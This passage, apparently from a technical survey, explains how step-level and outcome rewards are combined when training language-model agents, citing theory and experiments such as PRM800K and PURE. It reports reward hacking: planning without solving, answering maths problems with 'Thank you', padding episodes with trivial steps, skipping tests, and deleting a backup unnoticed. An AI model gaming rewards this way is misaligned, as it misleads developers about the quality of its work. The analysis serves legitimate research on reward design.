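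The result assumes a finite number of situations and actions, episodes of fixed length, step rewards between 0 and 1 whose averages depend only on the situation and action, and a verdict equal to the sum of those rewards. Efroni and colleagues measure success by regret, the total shortfall against the best policy. Over K episodes, their algorithms' regret grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many episodes roughly halve the bound on the average shortfall per episode. The algorithms achieve this by deliberately trying steps whose rewards are still uncertain. REINFORCE, the simple method from the first section, can need exponentially more episodes as episodes get longer when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

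The regret bound also grows with the number of states, S, and the number of actions, A. The practical version for an agent that doesn't know how its environment works contains S² · A^1.5 · H^1.5. A language-model agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so S is huge and the bound is too large to be informative.

Many verdicts are yes or no. It is easy to check whether a robot has folded the laundry and hard to put a number on each movement of its arm. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, therefore let the total set the probability of a pass:

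P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w·φ₁ + w·φ₂ + … + w·φₙ

Here φᵢ is a list of known features of step i, and w holds the unknown weight of each feature. This is ordinary logistic regression on the summed features of an episode. The analysis assumes that verdicts really follow this formula, that the summed features have length at most 1 and that w has length at most some known B. Regret over N episodes then grows like √N, but the algorithm may be too slow to run, because finding its next policy can be very hard. A fast version has regret that grows like N^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many episodes. It needs the further assumption that the agent can reach behaviour that reveals every combination of features. (The √N result doesn't even need the features to add up over steps.)

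With a logistic curve applied to the total, one bad step can act a little like a veto. A step that contributes −10 to z cuts an episode's chance of passing from 95 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, however many good steps surround it. But B must then be at least 10, and the main term in the regret bound can grow by a factor of e^(B/2), about 150, so the guarantee is weaker when a single step can affect the verdict more.

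### Sharing out the return

When there are too many situations to count, a neural network can estimate step rewards from the content of the steps, as Early and colleagues' network did. This is called return decomposition, a term from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018). The network in *RUDDER* reads an episode one step at a time and, after each step, predicts the final return. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction stays at 0.8 for six steps, falls to 0.3 when the agent overwrites a shared file, and stays there until a verdict of 0.3 arrives. The first step gets the opening prediction of 0.8, the overwriting gets −0.5, and every other step gets 0. These rewards add up to the return of 0.3.

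Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that dividing the return this way leaves the best policies unchanged, provided the step rewards still add up to each episode's return. A poor division slows learning but doesn't change its goal. For the same reason, the method can't correct a wrong verdict. If nobody checks the backup, the return doesn't fall when the agent deletes it, so the network isn't trained to lower its prediction.

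Credit can also go to the wrong step. If an error message appears two steps after the mistake, a network can predict the return just as well from the message and ignore the mistake. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

A simpler version fits step rewards by least squares, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the return. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, point out that the problem is ill-posed, because there are far fewer verdicts than steps and many sets of step rewards fit equally well. Their method picks b of an episode's n steps at random, adds up the predicted rewards and multiplies by n/b to estimate the total. This saves computation, and they prove that on average it also adds a penalty to the loss:

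(n² / b) · (1 − (b − 1)/(n − 1)) · Var(r̂)

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. With b = n the penalty vanishes. With b = 1 it is so strong that, for episodes of equal length, each step simply gets its share of the average return of the episodes it appears in. Ren and colleagues found the penalty crucial to good results on simulated robots.

When a disaster is rare, the penalty favors the wrong predictions. Episode A from the first section has nineteen steps at 0.9 and one at 0. If the network predicts those scores exactly and b is 5, the penalty is 2.4. Predicting 0.855 for every step gives the same total of 17.1 with no penalty. Episodes where nothing went wrong can correct this, because their ordinary steps still score 0.9, but the learner needs enough of them to outweigh the penalty's bias toward smooth rewards.

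Later methods keep the total but change how they divide it. *RED* (2024) rewards each token of a language model's answer by how much it changes a reward model's score. *EBaReT* (2025), a system for bidding on advertisements, gives each step a positive share of the total for its stretch of the episode, so even a terrible step earns a positive reward if that total is positive.

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, study rewards that each cover a stretch of steps, from a single step to a whole episode. The existing methods they tested did worse as the stretches got longer. This suggests that grading a long agent run in several pieces would help, if that is practical for the developer.

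The sum may also be the wrong rule. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health app that sends several suggestions in a day, which together affect how committed the user is to being active. A fifth reminder may well undo the good of the first. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) treats the sum as one case of a wider family of rules, in which the better of two ways to finish an episode is the same whatever came before. The worst-step rule falls outside this family because, after one step with a score of 0, every way of finishing gets the same verdict.

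### One terrible step among many

If the verdict is the mean of the step scores, reducing one step's score from 0.9 to 0 lowers the verdict by 0.9/20 = 0.045 in a 20-step episode and by 0.009 in a 100-step episode.

Now let the grader be imprecise, so that verdicts on equally good episodes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. To find out whether the step does harm, a developer compares episodes that contain it with episodes that don't. For a test at 5 per cent significance with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula for the number of episodes in each group is

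2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.2² / (drop in the verdict)²

| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the verdict | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Episodes per group | about 310 | about 7,750 |
| Steps per group | about 6,200 | about 775,000 |

If episodes are five times as long, the test needs 25 times as many episodes and 125 times as many steps. This is also an easy version of the problem, because the developer already suspects a particular step and has two groups that are otherwise alike.

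The theory of label proportions requires fewer episodes because it assumes an exact verdict. If the verdict is the true share of good steps and 10 per cent of the other steps are bad, the only noise comes from those other steps, and it partly averages out in a long episode. Detecting one step's change from good to bad then takes about 27 episodes per group at 20 steps and 140 at 100, so the number of episodes grows roughly in proportion to the length. With a grader who is typically off by 0.2, it grows with the square of the length, because the grader's error doesn't shrink in longer episodes.

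Averaging only the worst fifth of the steps, as Shanmugam and colleagues did with heartbeats, recovers much of the loss. The same fall in one step's quality from 0.9 to 0 then lowers the verdict by 0.225 in a 20-step episode and by 0.045 in a 100-step episode, and the test needs about 12 and 310 episodes, respectively. This helps only if the grader actually judges episodes that way.

For ordinary quality, as opposed to disasters, the averaging rule has the advantage of separating an episode with one bad step from an episode with ten, which a pass or fail under the worst-step rule cannot do. If 10 per cent of steps are bad, practically every 100-step episode fails under the worst-step rule, so the verdicts carry almost no information. The share of good steps still varies between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so averaging gives the learner a useful signal if the grader is accurate.

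Averaging also reduces the effect of grading errors. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1 per cent of good steps as bad. Under the worst-step rule, 63 per cent of flawless 100-step episodes then fail. Under the averaging rule, they score 0.99 on average. But averaging also hides a serious mistake by the agent, such as deleting a backup, and the mean alone doesn't show whether a low mark reflects a mistake like that or a grading error.

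### When episodes differ in length

For episodes of equal length, the mean and the sum differ only by a constant factor, so everything above applies to both. When lengths vary, the ranking by sum depends on where zero is on the scale. In the first section's example, thirty steps at 0.8 total 24 and twenty steps at 0.9 total 18, so the sum ranks the longer episode first. Subtracting 0.85 from every score, so that zero means "about average", changes the totals to −1.5 and 1.0 and reverses the order. Adding up how far each step falls short of 1 also reverses it, because the longer episode falls short by 6 and the shorter one by only 2. The mean ranks the twenty-step episode first in all three cases.

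With a sum, a developer has to decide how to score a step that does neither good nor harm. If that score is above zero, each such step raises the total, so using the total as a reward encourages the agent to add unnecessary steps. With a mean, a useful step can lower the verdict, as when a step scores 0.7 in an episode that was averaging 0.9.

A learner can convert an average verdict into a total by multiplying it by the number of steps, then recover step scores by least squares as before. The multiplication also enlarges the grader's errors. A standard deviation of 0.2 in the average becomes 4 in the total for a 20-step episode and 20 for a 100-step episode, so the fit should give the longer episode a twenty-fifth of the shorter one's weight.

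## The verdict as the final result alone

When only the final result counts, the verdict is often a simple pass or fail. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, writes it as

R = R_w + (R_c − R_w) · 1[the final result is correct]

where the last factor is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. A correct result earns R_c, usually 1, and any other result earns R_w, usually 0 or −1.

### How equal credit separates unequal steps

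As the first section explained, group training gives every step of an episode the same credit. But similar steps occur in many episodes, and their average credit depends on how often those episodes pass. Suppose a coding agent runs the tests before submitting in half of its attempts. Attempts that include the tests pass 60 per cent of the time, and those that skip them pass 40 per cent. Half of all attempts therefore pass, so GRPO scores a pass about +1 and a failure about −1. Although nobody grades the decision to test, running the tests earns +0.2 on average and skipping them earns −0.2.

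With raw verdicts of 1 and 0, the average push on a step comes down to

A = P(pass | situation, step) − P(pass | situation)

which reinforcement learning calls the step's advantage. Verdicts on whole episodes are a noisy way to measure it. By the same formula as for averages, a developer would need about 94 attempts of each kind to detect a difference between 60 and 40 per cent, and about 9,800 to detect one between 51 and 49.

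The comparison also needs both passes and failures on the same task. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every verdict equals the group's mean, so every step gets zero credit. When the agent succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, this happens in 66 per cent of groups.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) shows that a verdict can be only loosely related to the quality of the reasoning behind it. The researchers took solutions from two language models, kept the first 90 per cent of the reasoning, and regenerated the rest. Some of the new endings turned correct solutions into incorrect ones, or the reverse. According to the paper, the quality of short correct solutions is especially uncertain, so rewarding them can reinforce weak reasoning.

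### Scoring a step by its chance of success

A developer can reduce this noise by restarting the task several times from the point just after a step. If six of eight runs pass, the estimated chance of success is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.15. Researchers call these runs Monte Carlo rollouts. The quantity they estimate is

Q(x, a) = P(pass | the agent takes step a in situation x, then follows its policy)

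The average of Q over the steps the agent might take in x is V(x), the chance of success before it chooses one. The advantage is A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x).

Eight runs per step in a 64-step episode add up to 512 extra runs. The developer also has to restore the environment each time, which is difficult if the agent has already sent an email to a customer.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut that labels a step 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds and 0 otherwise. Steps with very different chances of success can therefore get the same label. With eight rollouts, a step that leaves a 10 per cent chance of success gets the label 1 in 57 per cent of cases, and a step that leaves a 50 per cent chance almost always gets the same label.

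AgentPRM itself is a process reward model for agents. Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's actions often have no clear-cut correctness. If an agent clicks the wrong button on a website, for example, it can press the back button and lose almost nothing. They therefore score a step by its promise, which is Q, and its progress, which is the advantage. In their tasks an action always has the same effect and no reward arrives before the end, so progress equals the change in promise since the previous step:

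progress = Q(xₜ, aₜ) − Q(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

This is the same kind of difference that *RUDDER* uses to share out a return.

Xi and colleagues avoid most of the rollouts by training the model partly on its own later predictions, a method called temporal-difference learning. Suppose the model predicts a 0.6 chance of success after step 7 and 0.8 after step 8. The rise suggests that 0.6 was too low, so the training target for step 7 moves part of the way towards 0.8. Only the target for the last step comes directly from the verdict, but the verdict's influence spreads back to earlier steps as training continues.

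The training loss penalises errors in promise and, with an adjustable weight, errors in progress. Xi and colleagues motivate the progress term with the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. Leaving looks like a step away from the goal but is necessary. An exact estimate of promise would already account for this, since the agent can't succeed without logging in. The progress labels are differences between promise labels, so they contain no new information about the task. They probably help by training the model to estimate differences between neighbouring steps more accurately, which matters when choosing an action.

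The table gives results on a shopping task and two games. A language model with 3 billion parameters proposed actions, and a scorer chose which to pursue. The search kept eight partial episodes at a time and tried eight actions from each.

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM (promise and progress) | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

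The distinction between promise and progress matters more when the scores are used as rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, whereas Q-values can favour a worse one. Suppose a developer trains a new agent using the Q-values of a reference policy that starts with a 0.5 chance of success. On one route, the reference policy would usually fail but the new agent has learned to succeed every time, and the three steps have Q-values of 0.2, 0.2 and 1. On another route, the Q-values are 0.9, 0.9 and, on average, 0.9.

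| | Chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Second route | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Adding Q-values rewards the agent repeatedly for being in a promising position, so the second route scores higher. Adding advantages instead cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final chance of success minus the initial 0.5, so the better route scores higher.

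### Harm that leaves success unchanged

A chance-of-success score can miss serious harm, as the backup example in the first section showed. If the chance of passing the final test is 0.8 both before and after the agent deletes the backup, the deletion's promise is 0.8 and its progress is 0, the same scores as for reading a harmless log file. If the deletion also frees disk space that the job needs, the chance might rise to 0.85, and the deletion's progress would be +0.05.

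More rollouts wouldn't change this, because the numbers already reflect the test results accurately. To penalise the deletion, the developer has to make the final test check for backups or score the step by some other standard.

Cao and colleagues took the second approach in their audit of customer-service agents. They counted an episode as a success only if the task passed and the agent also met six conditions, such as following policy and reporting data accurately. They did this by multiplying the task result by six pass-or-fail scores, which amounts to adding a worst-step rule to the outcome check. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79 to 58 per cent. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68 to 16 per cent and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61 to 27, so Kimi-K2-Thinking moved ahead of Mistral-Large-3.

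A language model applied the conditions, and the researchers read all 131 airline episodes in which it had found a violation despite a successful result. They confirmed the violation in 94 to 95 per cent of these episodes for each model tested. Some violations went beyond wording, and the largest group for GPT-5, at 35 per cent, was actions that broke the policy. But the conditions treat every violation as equally disqualifying, so the lower success rates don't show how much harm the agents would have done.

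### What it costs to do without step labels

When step quality does affect the result, several recent theorems appear to conflict on how many more episodes an agent needs if nobody labels its steps.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study learning from a fixed collection of episodes. The learner fits step rewards to the episode totals by least squares, attaches the fitted rewards to a second batch of episodes, and then runs any algorithm that needs step rewards. With N episodes of H steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

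H^1.5 · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

|R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often that combination occurs in the data.

The result is useful because C refers to single steps rather than whole episodes. Suppose the old policy chose between two options with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and earlier choices didn't affect later situations. A new policy that always picks the first option follows a path that only one in 1,048,576 old episodes would be expected to take. Yet each of its choices occurs in half of them, so C is only 2. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H. Those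 factors can still be large. With everything else fixed, going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies the number of episodes in this bound by 125.

This theorem assumes that the "outcome", meaning the verdict, is the sum of the true step rewards. A final check fits this assumption if the last step earns 1 or 0 and every other step earns 0. But then labels for the true step rewards would add no information to the verdict. A judge's opinion of whether each step was careful is a different kind of label.

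Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the question to an agent that collects its own data. If a single collection of data could cover what every candidate policy does, and the learner's candidate functions are rich enough, learning from episode totals takes only about H times as many episodes as learning from step rewards. Fitting rewards first and then exploring can fail because the agent may get stuck where its episodes never correct the fitted rewards, so the algorithm has to fit rewards and expected future returns together.

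Without good coverage, learning from totals can take far more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when the episodes are very short. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on d features. The number of episodes the learner needs grows roughly with d² when it sees step rewards, but exponentially in d when it sees only totals. With only totals, the task becomes a known hard problem in which the payoff is flat almost everywhere, so the agent learns very little until it happens to try something close to the right answer.

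Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, finds a cost that grows exponentially with the length of the process. The paper treats reasoning chains and factory lines alike as a sequence of stages, each of which partly blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. Let Δ² measure how different a good and a bad step t make the situation immediately afterwards, and let η, between 0 and 1, be the largest share of that difference that survives each later stage. In a process of H stages, the difference visible in the final result is at most

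η^(H−t) · Δ²

and the number of results needed to tell good from bad, with a total error rate of ε, is at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, approximately ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η). Steps further than this from the end affect the final result too weakly to be judged from n results.

Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. If η is 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so final testing can't reach the earliest stages and the line needs an intermediate inspection. If η is 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages and final testing may be enough. The same formula, without the factor (1 − ε)², gives the approximate number of wafers for other distances.

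| Stages until the next check | η = 0.85 | η = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 290 | 70 |
| 50 | 17,000 | 970 |
| 100 | 57 million | 190,000 |

An inspection halfway along the line therefore cuts the number of wafers required from about 17,000 to 290 when η is 0.85. A small change in the process accounts for the difference between the two columns. If a wafer is either good or bad and each stage switches it from one to the other with probability p, then η = (1 − 2p)², so the two values of η correspond to switching rates of 3.9 and 2.6 per cent. Few developers could estimate an agent's switching rate precisely enough to know which column applies.

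Running the same task many times adds limited information, because attempts that share a starting point tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of ρ, any number of attempts provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 on grade-school mathematics problems, which limits each problem to the equivalent of about two independent attempts. This limit applies to conclusions about a kind of step across many problems. For a single step in one episode, rollouts with fresh randomness are independent, so running more of them improves the estimate.

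*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, analyzes how many examples are needed to learn a verifier, a program that judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, learning from final answers alone takes more examples than learning from step labels, by a factor on the order of n/ln n, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The gap exists only if two of the possible generators produce the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps, a condition called chain non-redundancy.

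The theorem's stated bounds don't establish this ratio. With T examples, the verifier's error is at most d · n · ln(T/n)/T with step labels and at least d · n · ln(T)/T without them, where d measures the verifier's flexibility. These bounds differ only in the logarithm, not by a factor close to n. The experiment is better evidence. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8, while the formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. But Guo measured only one ratio at one typical length, which can't show how the gap grows.

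| Work | Goal of the learner | Extra cost without step labels | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, Rakhlin and Xie | A good policy from stored episodes | At most polynomial in length | The data cover each relevant situation and step |
| Chen and colleagues | A good policy through exploration | About a factor of H | One set of data could cover all policies |
| Emadi | Telling whether one step was good | Exponential in distance from the result | Every later stage blurs the difference |
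| Guo | A verifier for whole chains | Order of n/ln n | Chain non-redundancy |

Guo's ratio is compatible with the first row because n/ln n grows more slowly than n. Emadi's exponential growth is also compatible with it, because the coverage term C can grow exponentially in a long process where each step may fail. This problem especially affects language-model agents, because their situation includes everything they have read and written so far, so only one path leads to each situation. Covering the last step then requires covering the entire episode, which removes the advantage of counting single steps.

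Raising the pass rate is also a different goal from finding out whether a particular stage went wrong. In the 50-stage example with η = 0.85, if about half of all wafers pass, a bad first stage can change the pass rate by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Misjudging that stage therefore matters little for a learner trained only to raise the pass rate, but an engineer needs 17,000 results to tell whether the stage went wrong. Training an agent only to improve the final result is enough if that result captures everything the developer cares about. If a step can do harm apart from its effect on the result, the developer also needs to know whether that step went wrong.

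### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The outcome version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while the process version learned to imitate solutions written by people. They measured how often each version's final answer was wrong and how often its solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

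| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The paper's headline improvement in reasoning errors, from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent, compares the previous best system with the paper's own best one, though it is sometimes mistaken for this contrast. The real gap is smaller, and it is uncertain because people judged only 200 solutions per system and didn't always agree. The outcome version's error rate is 7.9 per cent if a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, and 31.7 per cent if one rater is enough.

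Training on final answers rewards a faulty step as much as a sound one when both lead to the right answer. In one example, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six a day, but then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

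Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more often with people's step labels (85 per cent) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77 per cent). The researchers suspect this is because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this model both to train the policy and to choose among its solutions, faulty steps among right answers fell to 5.5 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent when they used it only to choose among solutions from the policy trained on final answers. They caution that mathematics is a favourable case, since a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction.

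In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems, but their comparison was narrower. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and compared only the reward models that chose among them. The step labels came from PRM800K, which covers 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. Its top-ranked solutions had the right answer on 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

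The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways. A large process reward model labelled each step in one version and each whole solution in another, while the third version used only a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best. Whole-solution labels came second, ahead of the final-answer check, because that check accepts right answers with wrong reasoning. Part of the apparent advantage of step labels over answer checking therefore comes from removing these false positives, and the rest from showing where the first mistake is. The 78.2 per cent figure has the same weakness, since the researchers graded the chosen solutions by their final answers.

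More capable models still produce such false positives. *FAPO* (2025) used a language model as judge and found unreliable reasoning in 20 to 40 per cent of the correct solutions from several models. During training, accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of correct solutions stayed near 30 per cent. The judge's mistakes may account for some of this. The paper also treats flawed solutions as useful early in training, when a model can't yet solve a problem properly, so penalising them from the start could slow learning.

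Sometimes the result is wrong and the check misses it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a weak set of programming tests with training on a stricter one. Of the programs that earned a reward from the weak tests, 8.8 per cent failed the stricter ones. An audit confirmed that about 48 per cent of these failing programs were wrong (uncertainty range 36 to 60 per cent). The others included acceptable programs that failed because of a defective test or a timeout. Stricter tests would reject many of the wrong programs, but they wouldn't detect that an agent had deleted a backup while writing a correct one.

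## What policies learn when each rule supplies the reward

A developer who can score single steps still has to combine the scores into a reward. A poor rule for combining them does more damage in training than in grading finished episodes, where it gives some of them the wrong mark. In training, the policy shifts towards whatever the rule rewards too highly, so later episodes contain more of it.

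### The credit each step receives

Training usually credits a step with the reward that arrives from that step onwards. Under a sum, this is the step's own score plus all later scores. Under a mean, it is that total divided by the number of steps. Under the outcome-only rule, every step gets the verdict. The minimum doesn't add up step scores, so it needs its own definition of credit.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, supply one. They noticed that researchers who choose among finished solutions often take the lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If step w has the lowest score r_w, the credit for step t is

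Gₜ = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

When an episode's reward is its lowest step score, the steps before the worst one share that score because they led the model to it. Steps after it get nothing because they don't affect the minimum.

Standard training software adds up rewards, so PURE changes each score before the software sees it:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The lowest scores get the most weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score, every other score becomes zero, and their sum is exactly Gₜ. This is the softmax pooling from the second section, applied to quality instead of badness.

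Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model's actual solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The solution has three planning steps and six solving steps. Their scorer gives positive scores to correct steps and negative scores to incorrect ones. The last column applies their formula at T = 0.1, the temperature they used in training. The table shows all credits before any comparison with other solutions.

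| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, PURE at T = 1 | Credit, PURE at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
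| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum makes the planning steps more likely and every solving step less likely, including the two correct ones. A policy can therefore learn to plan without solving anything. PURE makes all nine steps less likely, as an outcome check would, since the final answer was wrong.

At T = 1, the largest penalty falls on step 5, the first mistake. At T = 0.1, the first five steps all get the same penalty, so the penalties no longer show which step was the mistake. The policy can then learn that good planning isn't at fault only from comparisons between solutions, much as it does with verdicts on whole episodes.

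The formula also has a flaw that comes from softmax pooling. A solution's reward can rise when one of its steps gets worse, though the increase is small at T = 0.1.

### Summing against taking the minimum

To get step scores, Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K, the dataset in which people marked the steps of math solutions. The model reached an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, a point above the best score reported by the benchmark's creators. The team then trained three language models on about 8,000 competition problems. Each update used 64 problems with eight solutions each, and a solution's credit depended on how it compared with the other seven.

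There were three kinds of reward. One used only the step scores, without any correct answers. Another used only a check of the final answer. The third used step scores on every problem and added the answer check on a tenth of them, about 800. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with step scores combined by PURE's version of the minimum.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer check only | Both |
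|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When the researchers summed the step scores instead, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at about update 25. By update 80, the model's average score had fallen to around 30, well below where it started. Adding the answer check on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

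Under the minimum rule, runs that used step scores also learned faster, needing about 30 per cent as many updates as runs that used the answer check alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks.

The combined reward's 53.3 average depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where it scored 82.5 and step scores alone scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the two runs average within a point of each other. The paper also reports an average of 49.3 for five scores that actually average 48.3. Still, the combined reward came first on all three models, so the benefit of a few known answers is probably real but smaller than the headline result suggests.

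The collapse of the sum is harder to interpret. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a sum grows with the number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single score. In the example above, the sum's credits run from −1.24 to 2.54, so its updates are much larger. A run with the mean would have kept the rewards small while still letting good steps offset bad ones. The main comparison doesn't include one, so it is unclear how much of the collapse came from offsetting and how much from the size of the rewards. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the collapse to offsetting, in which a few high-scoring steps can compensate for incorrect ones.

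### Three ways to score well without solving the problem

Training on an imperfect reward often leads to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to earn reward without doing the task. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds.

In the first, the model only plans. This is the failure in the table. Summing causes it by rewarding planning steps even when the solution that follows is wrong.

In the second, the model writes its whole solution as one step. This happened because of the baseline, the amount that training subtracts from a reward to compare it with other attempts. One version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step. Suppose solutions typically earn 0.5 in total over ten steps, so the baseline is 0.05 per step. A ten-step solution that earns 0.5 ends up with 0.5 − 10 × 0.05 = 0, while a one-step solution with the same total ends up with 0.45. The model therefore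 stopped dividing its work into steps, and the step scorer had no separate steps to compare. A baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps removed the incentive.

The third kind appeared at about update 270 under the minimum rule, with step scores as the only reward. The model began answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer processes a solution from left to right, so it scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. "Thank you" contains no error, so it scores well, and with no bad step in the solution, the minimum is high. The step-score reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

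The minimum rule delayed reward hacking from about update 25 to update 270 but didn't prevent it. Cheng and colleagues saw this third kind of hacking in every run that relied on step scores alone. The published accuracies come from the best version of the model saved during each run, so they don't show the damage. Without known answers, a developer would have trouble telling which version to keep. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems fixed the hacking, because "Thank you" never contains the right answer.

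Training collapsed in a different way when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run. At update 361, the model produced long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check. Training then reinforced the repetition, and performance collapsed within five updates. Giving repetitive solutions zero reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

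### Padding with easy steps

A policy can also raise a sum or a mean by adding steps that are easy to get right. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, nine scoring 0.8 and one scoring 0.2. If it then re-reads ten files, a scorer might well give each of those steps 1, since nothing about them is wrong. That would raise the sum from 7.4 to 17.4 and the mean from 0.74 to 0.87.

| Episode | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
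|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten steps | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Plus ten steps at 1.0 | 17.4 | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Plus ten steps at 0.5 | 12.4 | 0.62 | 0.2 |

When an agent pads its work with extra steps, the sum of the step scores rises whether those steps are trivial and flawless or mediocre. The mean rises only if the new steps score above the current average, so it rewards flawless trivial steps but not mediocre ones. Adding a step can't raise the minimum. An outcome check doesn't reward padding either, unless the extra steps improve the result.

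The minimum creates the opposite incentive, because every additional step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of scoring 0, a 10-step episode avoids a zero 90 per cent of the time and a 100-step episode only 37 per cent. An agent can therefore raise its expected reward by leaving out useful work, such as a final round of tests. The "Thank you" solutions are an extreme example of this.

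A reward that counts successes can also lead to something similar to padding. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, rewards an episode by the number of tests it passes. *T1* warns that agents can learn to prolong episodes to pass more tests, causing the number of turns to grow uncontrollably. Its main run nevertheless used the plain count, with no penalty for length.

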